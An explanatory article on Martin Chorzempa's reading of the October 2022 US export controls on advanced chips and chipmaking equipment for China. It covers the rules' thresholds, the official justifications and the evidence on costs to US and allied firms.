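# Martin Chorzempa on the October 2022 US chip export controls against China

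## The October 2022 rules and Chorzempa's writing on them

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems and supercomputers, and of the equipment for making advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the rules. *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls them "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations". Martin Chorzempa, a senior fellow at the Peterson Institute for International Economics (PIIE), another Washington think tank, publicly gave his interpretation of the rules within three weeks and published on them the following March.

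Chorzempa worked on Chinese finance before he turned to chips. According to ChinaFile's *Martin Chorzempa*, he studied financial regulation and Chinese financial technology as a Fulbright Scholar in Germany and a Luce Scholar at Peking University, and worked for the China Finance 40 Forum, a think tank in Beijing. He joined PIIE in 2017 and became a senior fellow in January 2021. His research there covers digital currency, export controls and the screening of foreign investment. His book *The Cashless Revolution*, on China's reinvention of money, came out in 2022. He has been the institute's Dennis Weatherstone Senior Fellow since 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Martin Chorzempa*.

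His fullest early statements on the rules are these:

- **27 October 2022.** A panel discussion on the podcast and newsletter ChinaTalk, with three analysts of technology and China: Reva Goujon, Jay Goldberg and Doug O'Laughlin. The recording is ChinaTalk's *US-China Chip War* (2022). The host, Jordan Schneider, in *US-China Chip War with the Chip Avengers*, published the conversation as text.
- **March 2023.** A paper for the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), Chorzempa and von Daniels (2023), in *New US Export Controls*. It explains American policy to European governments and recommends what they should do about it. It also links to an earlier PIIE post of his on the export controls against Russia.

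In October, Chorzempa was thinking aloud about a long and very new regulation, and he hedged ("as best I can gather"). The judgments in the March paper are more settled, but he shares them with his co-author, Laura von Daniels, who heads SWP's research on the Americas.

### How an export control works

Most export controls are licensing requirements. Chorzempa and von Daniels describe them as lists of goods, technology and services that the government can restrict by country (such as North Korea), by end use (such as military use) or by end user (such as the Chinese telecoms company Huawei). The best-known list of end users is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may receive US goods only under licence.

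A seller whose transaction falls under one of these restrictions must apply for a licence unless an exception applies. Officials may judge the application on its merits or start from a "presumption of denial", which Chorzempa and von Daniels equate with near-certain rejection. A licence requirement can therefore amount to a ban. The controls apply to the goods anywhere in the world, so a German buyer also needs permission to resell a controlled American chip to a Chinese firm.

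None of this applies to a chip that never enters the United States. Suppose a Chinese company designs a processor and pays TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, to produce it. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR), which exists for such cases, extends US export rules to a foreign-made item if two conditions hold. First, the item must be the direct product of certain US technology or software, or come out of a plant in which a major component is itself such a product. Second, the seller must know that the item is going to a particular country, use or customer.

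In the chip industry the first condition is easy to meet. By Chorzempa and von Daniels's figures, the United States supplies 42 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment and almost all of its chip-design tools. Plants in Seoul, Tokyo and Taipei all rely on American machines. The Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, but suppliers served the company from factories outside the United States. In August 2020 the administration applied the FDPR to Huawei, which closed off that route for chips made with US equipment.

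The October 2022 controls contain three versions of the FDPR. One covers advanced AI chips bound for China, another covers items for Chinese supercomputers, and the third covers foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. On ChinaTalk, Chorzempa called the FDPR "the really big gun" and pointed out that BIS had not applied it to memory chips or ordinary logic chips. As he understood the rules, Chinese customers could still order memory, and even 14-nanometre logic chips, from TSMC. That is right for most customers, but it leaves out the third version, which covers far more than AI chips for the 28 listed organisations. These include the chip designer Phytium, the computer maker Sugon and seven national supercomputing centres.

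### What the controls covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the full text of the rules as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which has four main parts. Chorzempa and von Daniels write that the rules run to 139 pages "largely in an attempt to focus them".

The first concerns AI chips. A chip needs a licence for China if it meets two thresholds. It must be able to move at least 600 gigabytes of data per second in and out, not counting traffic to its working memory. Its speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, must also reach 4,800. Multiplying by bit length puts chips that use different number formats on one scale, so 600 TOPS on 8-bit numbers and 300 TOPS on 16-bit numbers both score 4,800. Computers and circuit boards that contain such a chip need a licence as well, and applications face the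 presumption of denial. BIS expected the whole rule to add about 1,700 licence applications a year, 1,600 of them from this part.

The supercomputer control depends on how a chip or computer will be used. The rule defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second) at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit precision, within 41,600 cubic feet (roughly 1,180 cubic metres). Anyone supplying a chip or computer in the listed categories needs a licence if they know it will help to build, run or repair such a machine in China. Those categories include processors far too weak to count as AI chips under the first part, so a chip that a Chinese office could buy freely needs a licence if it is meant for a Chinese supercomputer.

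Chipmaking equipment comes under two layers of control. BIS listed certain machines by their technical features, among them tools that fill openings narrower than 40 nanometres with tungsten or cobalt, and these need a licence for any buyer in China. The other layer is much wider. It applies to any item at all under US export jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the seller knows that it will help to develop or produce chips at a Chinese plant that makes any of the following:

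- logic chips (processors) with non-planar transistors, or at a process node of 16/14 nanometres or less;
- DRAM, the working memory of computers, at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less (half the spacing between repeated features on the chip);
- NAND flash, the memory that stores data without power, with 128 layers or more.

A process node is the label for a generation of manufacturing, and a smaller number generally means a more advanced chip, as CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* explains. Non-planar transistors rise above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat in it. Because the logic threshold uses "or", either feature is enough to bring a plant under the control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release of the same day, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), describes the threshold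 more narrowly, as non-planar chips of 16 or 14 nanometres or below, but the regulation is the binding text.

The thresholds apply to the whole plant, so one that makes 14-nanometre chips on one line cannot avoid them by saying that a new machine is for older chips. If the seller does not know what a plant makes, a narrower set of chipmaking items still needs a licence. Licence applications for Chinese-owned plants above the thresholds face the presumption of denial, while those for plants in China owned by firms from the US or listed partner countries get case-by-case review. The rule also restricts supplies to Chinese companies that are trying to build their own chipmaking equipment.

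The last part restricts "US persons", a category that includes citizens and green card holders (Ambrose 2022, *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*). They need a licence to support chip production at plants above the same thresholds, even when the goods involved are otherwise outside US jurisdiction. For example, the equipment controls may not cover a machine with no American content that a foreign firm sells to an advanced Chinese plant, but an American engineer still needs a licence to ship it, arrange its shipment or service it. Older rules of this kind generally applied only if the person knew that the work served a weapons programme. BIS dropped that requirement for advanced chips, arguing that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which joins civilian and military industry, had made such knowledge too hard to obtain.

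The equipment controls took effect at once, the limits on US persons on 12 October, and the controls on AI chips and supercomputers on 21 October. Ambrose reported that firms had to suspend some activities in China immediately. BIS made one temporary exception, a licence valid until 7 April 2023 for companies that assemble or test controlled chips in China for customers elsewhere.

### A worked example: the A100 and the A800

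The A100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, shows how the AI chip thresholds worked. It was already restricted before October. In late August 2022, Nvidia and its rival AMD said the US government had restricted exports of their advanced chips (Euronews 2022). The October rule replaced instructions to particular companies with a test that anyone could apply.

Nvidia rates the A100 at 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying 624 by the bit length of 8 gives 4,992, just over the threshold of 4,800. (Nvidia also advertises a higher figure for calculations that skip zeros, but the rule doesn't count it.) The chip's data-transfer rate is 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the minimum in the rule, which covers "600 Gbyte/s or more". The A100 meets both conditions, so it needs a licence.

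By early November Chinese sellers were offering a substitute, the A800. The Express Tribune reported that a distributor's specifications listed a chip-to-chip transfer rate of 400 gigabytes per second. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* cited reports that the other key specifications were the same or nearly the same.

| | Threshold | A100 | A800 |
|---|---|---|---|
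| Computing power (TOPS × bits) | 4,800 or more | 4,992 | about the same |
| Data transfer (gigabytes per second) | 600 or more | 600 | 400 |
| Meets both, so controlled as an AI chip? | | Yes | No |

The A800 exceeds the rule's threshold for computing power, but the rule covers only chips that also meet its condition on transfer rate. Nvidia cut the transfer rate by a third and left the rest of the chip more or less unchanged. The chip is therefore slower when many of them work on one problem and have to keep exchanging results, as they do in training a large AI model. A single A800 working alone loses very little speed.

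Nvidia also told Reuters that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's test. This mattered because the rule covers chips that "have or are programmable to have" the forbidden transfer rate, so a software setting that a customer could undo would not have exempted the chip.

### The official reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule mainly on military grounds. It said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design and test nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and other arms, to speed up military planning and logistics, and to run autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It also cited human rights, because the same computing power runs AI tools that track and monitor citizens. For chipmaking equipment, the bureau also argued that the ability to make advanced chips inside China was itself contrary to US interests, because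 the chips are used in weapons as well as phones and military-civil fusion blurs the line between military and civilian customers.

President Biden's national security adviser had made a broader case three weeks earlier, in a speech on 16 September. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that the United States had long followed a "sliding scale", under which it was enough to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of competitors in key technologies. He said this approach was out of date and that, for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, "we must maintain as large of ...". He also argued that the controls the United States and its allies had put on Russia that year showed that export controls could impose costs on an adversary as well as serve as a preventive tool.

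The two justifications would support different rules. A government worried about missile design could, in principle, concentrate on supercomputers and military buyers. A government that wants the largest possible lead in chips also has reason to restrict commercial plants, whoever their customers are. Chorzempa and von Daniels treat Sullivan's speech as the roadmap for the policy that followed. On ChinaTalk, Chorzempa began with the speech, then pointed to the manufacturing thresholds as evidence of how far the administration meant to go.

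## What he thought the rules were meant to do

Chorzempa mainly argued on ChinaTalk that Washington had changed its aim. He said earlier controls were meant to "freeze or hold back" Chinese chipmaking, and he saw the new ones as an attempt to "roll back and degrade China's existing capabilities".

Chorzempa inferred the rules' purpose from their thresholds. A government that only wants to stop a rival from advancing can set thresholds just beyond what the rival can do today, but BIS set them at levels Chinese firms had already reached. Schneider records three examples Chorzempa gave: China could make logic chips at 14 to 16 nanometres, the chip designer Biren had processors that met the AI thresholds, and YMTC, a flash memory maker, had reached the memory threshold.

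The examples are sound, though Biren's case differs from the other two. According to CSIS, SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer, began mass production at 14 nanometres only in 2022, eight years after Intel. YMTC's memory was good enough that Apple had considered it for iPhones sold in China. Both companies make their chips in their own Chinese plants. Biren only designs chips, and Jay Goldberg pointed out in the same discussion that Chinese design firms depended on TSMC to make their chips, so Biren stood to lose access to a foreign factory.

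The thresholds alone can't show whether Washington wanted a rollback or a freeze. Rhodium Group, the research firm where Reva Goujon works, looked at the same facts and reached the opposite conclusion from Chorzempa. *Running Target*, which the firm wrote in September before the rules came out, predicted a threshold at 14 nanometres, noted that SMIC could already make such chips, and concluded that the White House wanted to "freeze China's capabilities in place". The firm reused the phrase in the title of its October analysis.

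A better test is what happens to a plant already over the threshold. A freeze would let it keep running with the machines it has, but the October rules cut off a Chinese-owned plant of this kind from American spare parts and engineers. Sheehan (2022), in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, reported that leading equipment makers had stopped servicing machines at Chinese plants, and that many of these machines need maintenance every couple of days. An export control can therefore take away an ability a country already has. Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS analysis, concluded that the United States was trying to put SMIC's 14-nanometre line and YMTC's most advanced plants out of business.

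Even some who spoke of a freeze described something close to a rollback. In *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, Rasser and Wolf (2022) wrote that the goal was to freeze Chinese logic manufacturing "above" the 16/14-nanometre level, which would be a step down for SMIC, already producing at 14 nanometres. They also expected the limits on US persons to contribute to an "eventual degradation" of Chinese abilities, because those limits affect existing production lines. So Chorzempa read the rules on chipmaking correctly, and their treatment of existing plants supports his reading better than the thresholds he cited.

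### Was the administration in a rush?

Since China had already reached the thresholds, Chorzempa also inferred that the administration was "in a bit of a rush" and felt it had to act right away.

This has some support. Doug O'Laughlin, another panellist, thought the regulations read as rushed because they went into minute detail about depositing metals on a chip but left out etching, another basic step in manufacturing. Rhodium had warned in September that the White House was trying to do a lot in "a compressed timeline" before the midterm elections.

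But officials had been working on the controls for a long time. On 27 October, the day of the ChinaTalk discussion, BIS head Alan Estevez said at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that his staff had worked on the rule "for a while" and that the timing "just worked out" (*A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez*, 2022). In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, traces the effort back to 2021.

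Officials may also have had a tactical reason for giving no notice. Kevin Wolf, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017, suggested in *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* (Schneider and Zhang 2022) that a public warning would have let companies ship goods ahead of the ban. The thresholds are weak evidence of haste, because an administration that had planned a rollback for years would have set them at the same level. If Chorzempa meant only that officials felt they could not wait, Estevez agreed with him, saying that BIS moved before its allies because "we felt we needed to".

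### Why some chips got the wider rule

Chorzempa also thought BIS had left the FDPR's gap on memory and ordinary logic chips "on purpose", setting the level of control for each kind of chip according to the agency's military concerns about it.

Rasser and Wolf offer a more practical reason for the AI chips. Factories outside the United States make them, and no other government restricted their sale, so an ordinary export control would have missed them. That explains why BIS needed the FDPR for AI chips, but not why it held back on memory and ordinary logic chips, which foreign factories also make in huge numbers. Chorzempa's explanation accounts for that restraint better, and Jake Sullivan's later account supports it. In ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, from late 2025, the former national security adviser says officials wanted a threshold with national security concerns above it and "broad-based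 commercial or consumer applications" below.

Under the controls, a Chinese phone maker could still buy advanced memory from abroad, but a Chinese company that wanted to make the same memory could not get American tools. Chorzempa (2023) wrote in a PIIE policy brief, *How US chip controls on China benefit and cost Korean firms*, that the controls largely did not restrict Korean firms' chip sales to China.

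Military concern does not explain how BIS treated chipmaking equipment, however. If BIS had graded everything by military importance, the machines that make advanced chips should have ranked near the top. But Rhodium Group's *Appendix Freeze in Place* (2022) shows that the controls on the newly listed machines came without an FDPR. Estevez gave two reasons at CNAS. Only American firms made the eleven or so machines, so there was not yet a foreign product for an FDPR to cover. He also expected Japan and the Netherlands, the other main suppliers of chipmaking equipment, to adopt matching controls before their companies could develop substitutes.

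Sullivan has since confirmed the diplomatic reason, telling ChinaTalk that the administration had "a general sense" that it should negotiate with allies over equipment "rather than just club them over the head". So BIS seems to have graded finished chips roughly as Chorzempa thought, and to have limited the equipment controls for the sake of US allies.

### The Cold War comparison

Chorzempa described the policy as a return to "Cold War-style thinking". He knew that Beijing used the phrase as an insult, but he meant it historically. He said the United States had long tried to keep a general lead over the Soviet Union and China in foundational technologies. He credited the idea to Wolf's interview with ChinaTalk two weeks earlier.

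In Wolf's account, Cold War controls had a strategic purpose and were aimed at a rival bloc. After 1996, under the Wassenaar Arrangement among supplier countries, governments controlled particular items because of their connection to weapons and avoided singling out countries. Sullivan brought the strategic purpose back in his speech.

Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, later gave the same history. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, recorded in September 2025, he says the Western allies never meant to let the Soviets stay just two generations behind. On this account, the "sliding scale" that Sullivan abandoned began only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and the United States had no comparable enemy.

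The Cold War comparison fits the aim of the rules, but it fits the amount of trade involved much less well. Sullivan said in October 2024 that returning to the Cold War model of "almost no trade" between rivals would be a mistake, as Medill on the Hill's *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade, underscores export controls* (2024) reported. Chorzempa and von Daniels also point out that the United States alone produced many of the most advanced technologies in the early Cold War, but now has a monopoly on far fewer.

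Chorzempa disagreed with Wolf about the motive for the rule. Wolf saw nothing in it to suggest a purely economic objective, but Chorzempa thought that "a sense of economic competition is also mixed in" with the military reasons, because regulators had decided they could no longer tell commercial and military uses apart and had to control both.

Memory chips are the best evidence for Chorzempa's view. On the panel, Schneider doubted that anyone needed "fancy memory chips" to model missiles. O'Laughlin could see a case for restricting memory, especially DRAM, because AI depends on it, but he found the rules "much more punitive" than that case required. Rhodium Group's *Freeze-in-Place* estimates that memory accounted for 90 per cent of Chinese companies' leading-edge capacity and logic for only 10 per cent, so the equipment controls most affected the part of the industry with the less obvious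 military use. It adds that restricting YMTC could keep a heavily subsidised competitor out of the flash memory market. None of this proves an economic motive, but officials concerned only with weapons would probably have paid less attention to flash memory.

### The view in March 2023

Chorzempa's emphasis was different five months later, when he and von Daniels told European governments in their SWP paper that Biden, unlike Trump, had "not embraced a broad 'decoupling' from China". They wrote that Washington had tried to tailor the controls to the most advanced chips and had avoided disrupting supplies of mature ones.

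This is compatible with "roll back and degrade", though it sounds milder. Tailoring limits how much of the industry the rules cover, while rollback is the intended effect on the part they do cover. A government can leave washing-machine chips alone and still try to shut down a 14-nanometre production line. The paper says the rules were meant to "hobble" China's attempt to make more advanced chips, and it refers to mature chips "that China can still produce", which implies there are others it no longer can.

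In October Chorzempa was talking about abilities China already had, while the March paper mostly looks ahead to what China might achieve. It says that if China succeeded, it could "neuter US leverage", displace foreign chip producers and supply its own military. In his July 2023 brief on Korea, Chorzempa gave only one purpose, keeping advanced semiconductors from China's military. That brief is about Korean companies, so the shorter explanation may not be evidence that he had changed his mind.

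The claim about tailoring is easier to dispute than the one about decoupling. O'Laughlin noticed that some of the listed metal-deposition technologies are also used at 28 and even 40 nanometres. Rhodium made a similar point about machines that can be used on both 14- and 22-nanometre lines. Officials may well have aimed at the most advanced chips and still restricted production of older ones.

### Other accounts of the purpose

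Allen thought the target was AI, and he called the whole policy "strangling with an intent to kill". He argued that the restrictions on Nvidia and AMD that became public in September 2022 had a weakness. Nvidia had about 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China, and banning its products alone would have sent those customers to Chinese designers, who could then have used the revenue to catch up. So Washington also restricted access to the design software and foreign factories that Chinese designers relied on. The equipment controls were meant to stop China from making the chips at home, and the controls on components were meant to stop it from building its own equipment.

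In this account, the damage to SMIC is meant to make the ban on AI chips last. The account also explains why the thresholds do not move. Allen expected the gap to widen as the rest of the world advanced and China stayed where it was. When someone at the CNAS event asked Estevez whether the line for chips would shift over time, he called it a floor and said he expected to be "standing on that floor".

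Estevez insisted that the actions were "purely about national security". He said nobody had ever told him to balance them against trade, and that decoupling was not the focus. Rasser and Wolf make this case more fully. The United States had for decades banned exports to China of anything designed for weapons, so the new rule could only be about commercial goods. Modern weapons design needs powerful computers, which need advanced chips, which need special machines and people to maintain them. They therefore conclude, as BIS did, that advanced chipmaking in China is a risk in itself.

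Rasser and Wolf also defend the timing of the controls against critics who wanted to wait. These critics expected American leverage to grow because AI was using more computing power every year. Rasser and Wolf reply that nobody can forecast this well, and that researchers might find methods that need much less computing power, which would reduce the leverage.

Goldberg doubted that the government knew what it wanted. Asked whether the policy was right, he replied, "right for what?" If officials meant to restrict every commercial technology with a military use, he said, this was "essentially economic Cold War", and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent would be among the companies harmed. He also expected the Chinese military to keep getting chips through shell companies. Together, these points are a problem for Estevez, because the army needs few chips and can hide its purchases, while large internet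 companies need many and can't. A questioner from the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, suggested to Estevez at CNAS that the controls might harm China's economy more than its military. Estevez replied that this could be a consideration but that national security would override it, so he accepted the economic damage as a side effect while denying that it was the aim.

Goujon thought the United States chose the thresholds deliberately, partly to tell its allies to "follow suit or else". Rhodium's October note gives four objectives for the policy, one of which is to compel foreign partners to follow. Estevez partly agreed. He called the American controls a "down payment" that showed allies the United States had "skin in the game", but he denied any coercion. The later decision to keep negotiating over equipment suggests that the signal was real but the threat behind it was weaker than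 Goujon supposed.

### What officials said later

Officials' accounts from 2025 favour Allen. Buchanan says that a small group arrived at the White House in 2021 convinced that computing power would decide progress in AI, and spent two years getting the controls in place. Chhabra, who was part of that group, told ChinaTalk that the development of language models was "a big focus" in 2022, and that nuclear modelling and weapons design were simply the easiest uses for people to understand at the time. He adds that those uses are real but do not require chips on the scale that export controls would affect, which is close to admitting that the public justification was not the main one. Buchanan, however, maintains that everything in the official justification was true, and that the controls made sense without any belief in human-level AI.

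Both men have reason to remember it this way. ChatGPT came out a few weeks after the rules and made an early interest in AI look far-sighted. Chhabra now works for the AI company Anthropic, which supports chip controls, and Buchanan does some advising for the company. But statements from before ChatGPT's release also support the claim. Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020 that the United States should pay attention to computing power, and in October 2022 Allen described the policy as an attempt to deny China the future of AI.

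Sullivan's recollections fit the March 2023 paper better than the October discussion. He says the administration rejected a "total technology blockade", partly because it feared Chinese retaliation, and he admits that it got some of the technical levels wrong. He also accepts that by negotiating with allies, it let China obtain more chipmaking equipment than it would have under a foreign direct product rule (FDPR). A government whose first aim was to roll back Chinese chipmaking would have found that hard to accept. Chorzempa's phrase therefore describes well how the rules treated SMIC's and YMTC's advanced plants, but officials seem to have cared about those plants mainly because China might eventually make its own AI chips.

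## What he said the controls would cost US and allied firms

In March 2023, Chorzempa and von Daniels wrote that the cost of the controls to American makers of chipmaking equipment "reaches into the billions", and that the Biden administration had decided the security benefits were greater. They found that trade-off acceptable if the United States was the only source of a product, or if there was a strong moral reason not to sell it. Otherwise, they warned, American firms could lose sales "without even harming China".

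### Lost sales and research budgets

Chip companies fund research from their sales. Chorzempa and von Daniels argued that a firm shut out of China must either move production abroad or lose the revenue that keeps it competitive. ITIF, a Washington think tank that wants chip controls kept to a minimum, estimated the effect on research in *Decoupling Risks* (2025). American chip firms earned about $77 billion in China in 2024, and the industry spent 17.7 per cent of its revenue on research. If these firms lost all their Chinese sales and kept spending the same share, they would cut research by about $14 billion a year, from a total of $56 billion. In ITIF's mildest case, in which Washington blacklists certain Chinese companies, American firms lose a tenth of their Chinese revenue and cut research by about $1 billion. Actual policy has been much closer to the mild case than to a total ban. ITIF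 also assumes that research spending falls in proportion to sales, which is disputed.

The rules affected equipment makers immediately. In the discussion Schneider published, Doug O'Laughlin described the earnings call of Lam Research, an American toolmaker, as "despondent", and said the company could not yet quantify the damage. Yet US exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell by only half a billion dollars, from $6.4 billion in 2022 to $5.9 billion in 2023, according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*.

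Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, a paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, report that China's equipment imports in December 2023 were nearly double those of a year earlier. Exports from the United States barely shared in that growth. Chorzempa's estimate of "billions" is plausible if it includes the growth that American toolmakers missed.

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, measured the effect on American suppliers when BIS put their Chinese customers on the Entity List or one of two similar lists. They compared these suppliers with similar-sized firms in the same industry that also sold to China but had no blacklisted customers, from three years before each listing to three years after. The affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and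 their workforce by 6.6 per cent relative to the comparison group. Their share prices dropped by 2.5 per cent more than market movements would explain, which cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion across all 156 suppliers.

The study covers 250 listings between 2010 and 2022, but the October 2022 rules mainly restricted categories of goods rather than particular customers. These numbers therefore do not measure the effect of those rules, although CSIS presents them that way. The estimates for revenue and jobs also leave out 17 cases in which the first listing was not the one that hurt the supplier's share price most. Some of those listings hardly affected the supplier's business, so leaving them out probably inflates the average loss.

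In the same study, the affected suppliers did not significantly cut their capital spending, which could be used to argue that the harm is exaggerated. CSIS took this as a sign that the controls had not yet changed some long-term investment plans. But Chorzempa was worried about research, not the plants and machines that capital spending covers.

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* tests the research question more directly. It uses earnings calls to identify which of the 30 companies in a leading semiconductor share index were affected by the October 2022 controls. The affected firms spent 68 per cent more on research in the two years after the controls than in the two years before, compared with a 27 per cent increase for the unaffected firms.

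This doesn't mean export controls are good for research, because the controls hit companies that sell to AI data centres. That market was booming, so a company could lose Chinese sales and still raise its research budget. The study's figures for the 2019 blacklisting of Huawei are easier to interpret because it came before the AI boom. Affected and unaffected firms both raised research spending by about 30 per cent. The cuts Chorzempa feared have therefore not shown up at the big listed companies so far, though CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* argues that losing market share in China could still weaken American firms over time.

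ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) is much more critical of the controls than Chorzempa is. It says the policy on AI chips has "largely been a failure since day one", because American firms need worldwide sales to pay for each new generation of chips. It cites the $5.5 billion loss that Nvidia reported when the Trump administration restricted its H20 chip in 2025. That restriction was a later rule, and Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the earlier ones. ITIF still supports controls on the most advanced chipmaking equipment if allies adopt them too.

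CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to one of the economists behind the New York Fed study, accepts that controls reduce American firms' sales. It argues that those firms' position relative to competitors matters more, and that the main danger is foreign companies undercutting the controls.

### Backfilling and the satellite precedent

Chorzempa shared the fear of backfilling, which happens when a foreign supplier takes over sales that a restricted firm has lost. China then gets the technology anyway, and the foreign supplier can use the revenue to outdo its American competitors.

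Chorzempa and von Daniels give the example of satellites. In 1999 the United States adopted stricter export controls on satellites than other countries had, and the US share of the satellite market fell from 73 to 25 per cent in a decade. They write that the US government itself concluded that the controls had weakened the American space industry while "doing nothing to protect" the technology.

Foreign satellite makers might have gained ground even without the controls, so the controls may not explain the whole drop in US market share. The satellite rules also applied to all buyers, including allies, while the October 2022 rules left American firms free to sell the same products in most of the world outside China.

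The satellite industry is a poor precedent for chips themselves. American firms supplied 53.4 per cent of the chips China bought in 2022, according to CSIS, and 50.7 per cent in 2024, according to ITIF. At the satellite industry's rate of decline, they would have lost nearly ten percentage points in those two years instead of about three.

Equipment is a closer match, because Japanese and European companies also make advanced machines. Bonnet and colleagues tested for backfilling with monthly trade figures from January 2017 to August 2024. They compared exports to China of the products the United States had restricted with exports of the same products to other countries, and with exports to China of unrestricted products from the chip supply chain.

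| Exports to China | Estimated effect of US controls, 2020–2023 |
|---|---|
| US chips | down 21 to 36 per cent, depending on the method |
| US equipment | no significant change |
| Equipment from other suppliers | up 66 per cent |
| of which from the EU | up 139 per cent |
| of which from Japan | up 65 per cent |

The increase from other suppliers is about $11.5 billion a year. These estimates combine four rounds of controls. For the October 2022 round alone, foreign equipment exports rose by 28 per cent.

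Much of this apparent backfilling was probably something else. American equipment exports did not fall significantly in these data, so foreign firms were mostly meeting new Chinese demand. Chinese buyers also stocked up because they expected the Netherlands and Japan to adopt their own controls. When Bonnet and colleagues allow for wider shifts in Chinese demand, the 66 per cent falls to about 37 per cent.

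Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi calculate in *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan* that lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, made up 99 per cent of the chipmaking equipment China imported from the Netherlands in 2022. No large American toolmaker sells these machines, so the Dutch company ASML was not taking over an American firm's orders.

Hayakawa (2024), in *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations*, used data that ended in September 2023 and got a different result. He found that American and Dutch equipment exports to China fell after October 2022, while Japanese exports did not change significantly. Timing probably explains the disagreement over Dutch exports. In Bonnet and colleagues' data, the rise in foreign equipment exports became clear only about eight months after a new control, so Hayakawa's data would not have covered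 most of it.

Japan's equipment exports to China grew after Tokyo introduced its own controls in July 2023. Hayakawa and colleagues estimate that they rose by roughly 75 per cent relative to exports to countries for which Japan kept easier licensing. The trade categories are broad, so the increase may partly reflect Chinese firms buying more of the machines that the controls did not cover. The study also finds a rise after the US rules of October 2022, but it is not statistically significant once the model accounts for seasonal patterns or existing trends. In 2025, Japan's equipment exports to China fell by 2.3 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *Japan's Chip Exports to China Surge as Bilateral Trade Rebounds* (2026).

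Trade totals don't show which Chinese companies bought the goods. The New York Fed study found that non-American suppliers of blacklisted Chinese firms gained revenue, which suggests they replaced some of the sales American firms lost. But in *The impact of US export controls on firms' export behavior*, Jinji, Ito and Matsuura (2025) used Japanese customs records that identify the buyer and found that Japanese firms sold significantly less to blacklisted Chinese companies. The same exporters sold more to other Chinese firms and to countries aligned with the United States.

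In *The ripple beyond borders*, Hayakawa and Ito found a similar pattern among 17 Japanese suppliers of Huawei, whose exports to China dropped in 2020 while their total sales held steady or rose. Suppliers that did a lot of research took longer to recover, perhaps because they had tailored their parts to Huawei. The Japanese firms seem to have found other customers more easily than the American suppliers in the New York Fed study, which had not replaced their lost Chinese customers three years later.

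### South Korea and the Micron question

In May 2023 China barred the American memory maker Micron from parts of its market, and American politicians and companies urged South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix not to take its place. Chorzempa examined this demand in his July 2023 brief on Korean firms, and Asia Business Daily's *US-China Tech Competition Battlefield* reported his argument. Korean companies had about 40 per cent of their production in China, which left them exposed to both the US and Chinese governments.

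He thought a ban on backfilling would be very hard to enforce. Memory chips reach customers through distributors and other channels, and he expected the market to recover in the second half of 2023, so nobody could tell whether a new order replaced a Micron chip or reflected rising demand. Because memory sales go up and down so much, the two sides would also struggle to agree on a baseline period. If the companies fixed their market shares among themselves, they would risk antitrust lawsuits, so governments would have to make the agreement.

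Refusing orders would be expensive too. ASML had plenty of customers outside China, but the Korean firms would be turning business away in a slump. Chorzempa thought the American equipment controls had helped the Korean firms, though, by keeping advanced tools from their Chinese competitors.

Any such help did not show up in sales immediately. Kim and Cho (2024) found in *The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports* that Korean chip exports fell significantly after October 2022, with memory among the worst-hit products, and that memory prices also fell. They attribute this to the controls. But the controls did not restrict most Korean chip sales to China, and Bonnet and colleagues find no significant change in chip exports to China from foreign suppliers taken together. Hayakawa notes that memory prices had already dropped dramatically in 2022 as pandemic demand faded,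 and that slump probably explains at least part of the Korean decline.

### Moving production and designing out

Chorzempa and von Daniels also warned that American firms might move production abroad to avoid the rules, as some had reason to do when Washington first blacklisted Huawei. Global supply chains have made this easier than in the 1990s, and American multinationals already do 17 per cent of their research outside the United States.

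The trade figures may reflect this. Bonnet and colleagues estimate that Singapore's equipment exports to China rose by 94 per cent. Customs data record where a machine was shipped from, not who owns the factory, so American firms may have made some of these machines.

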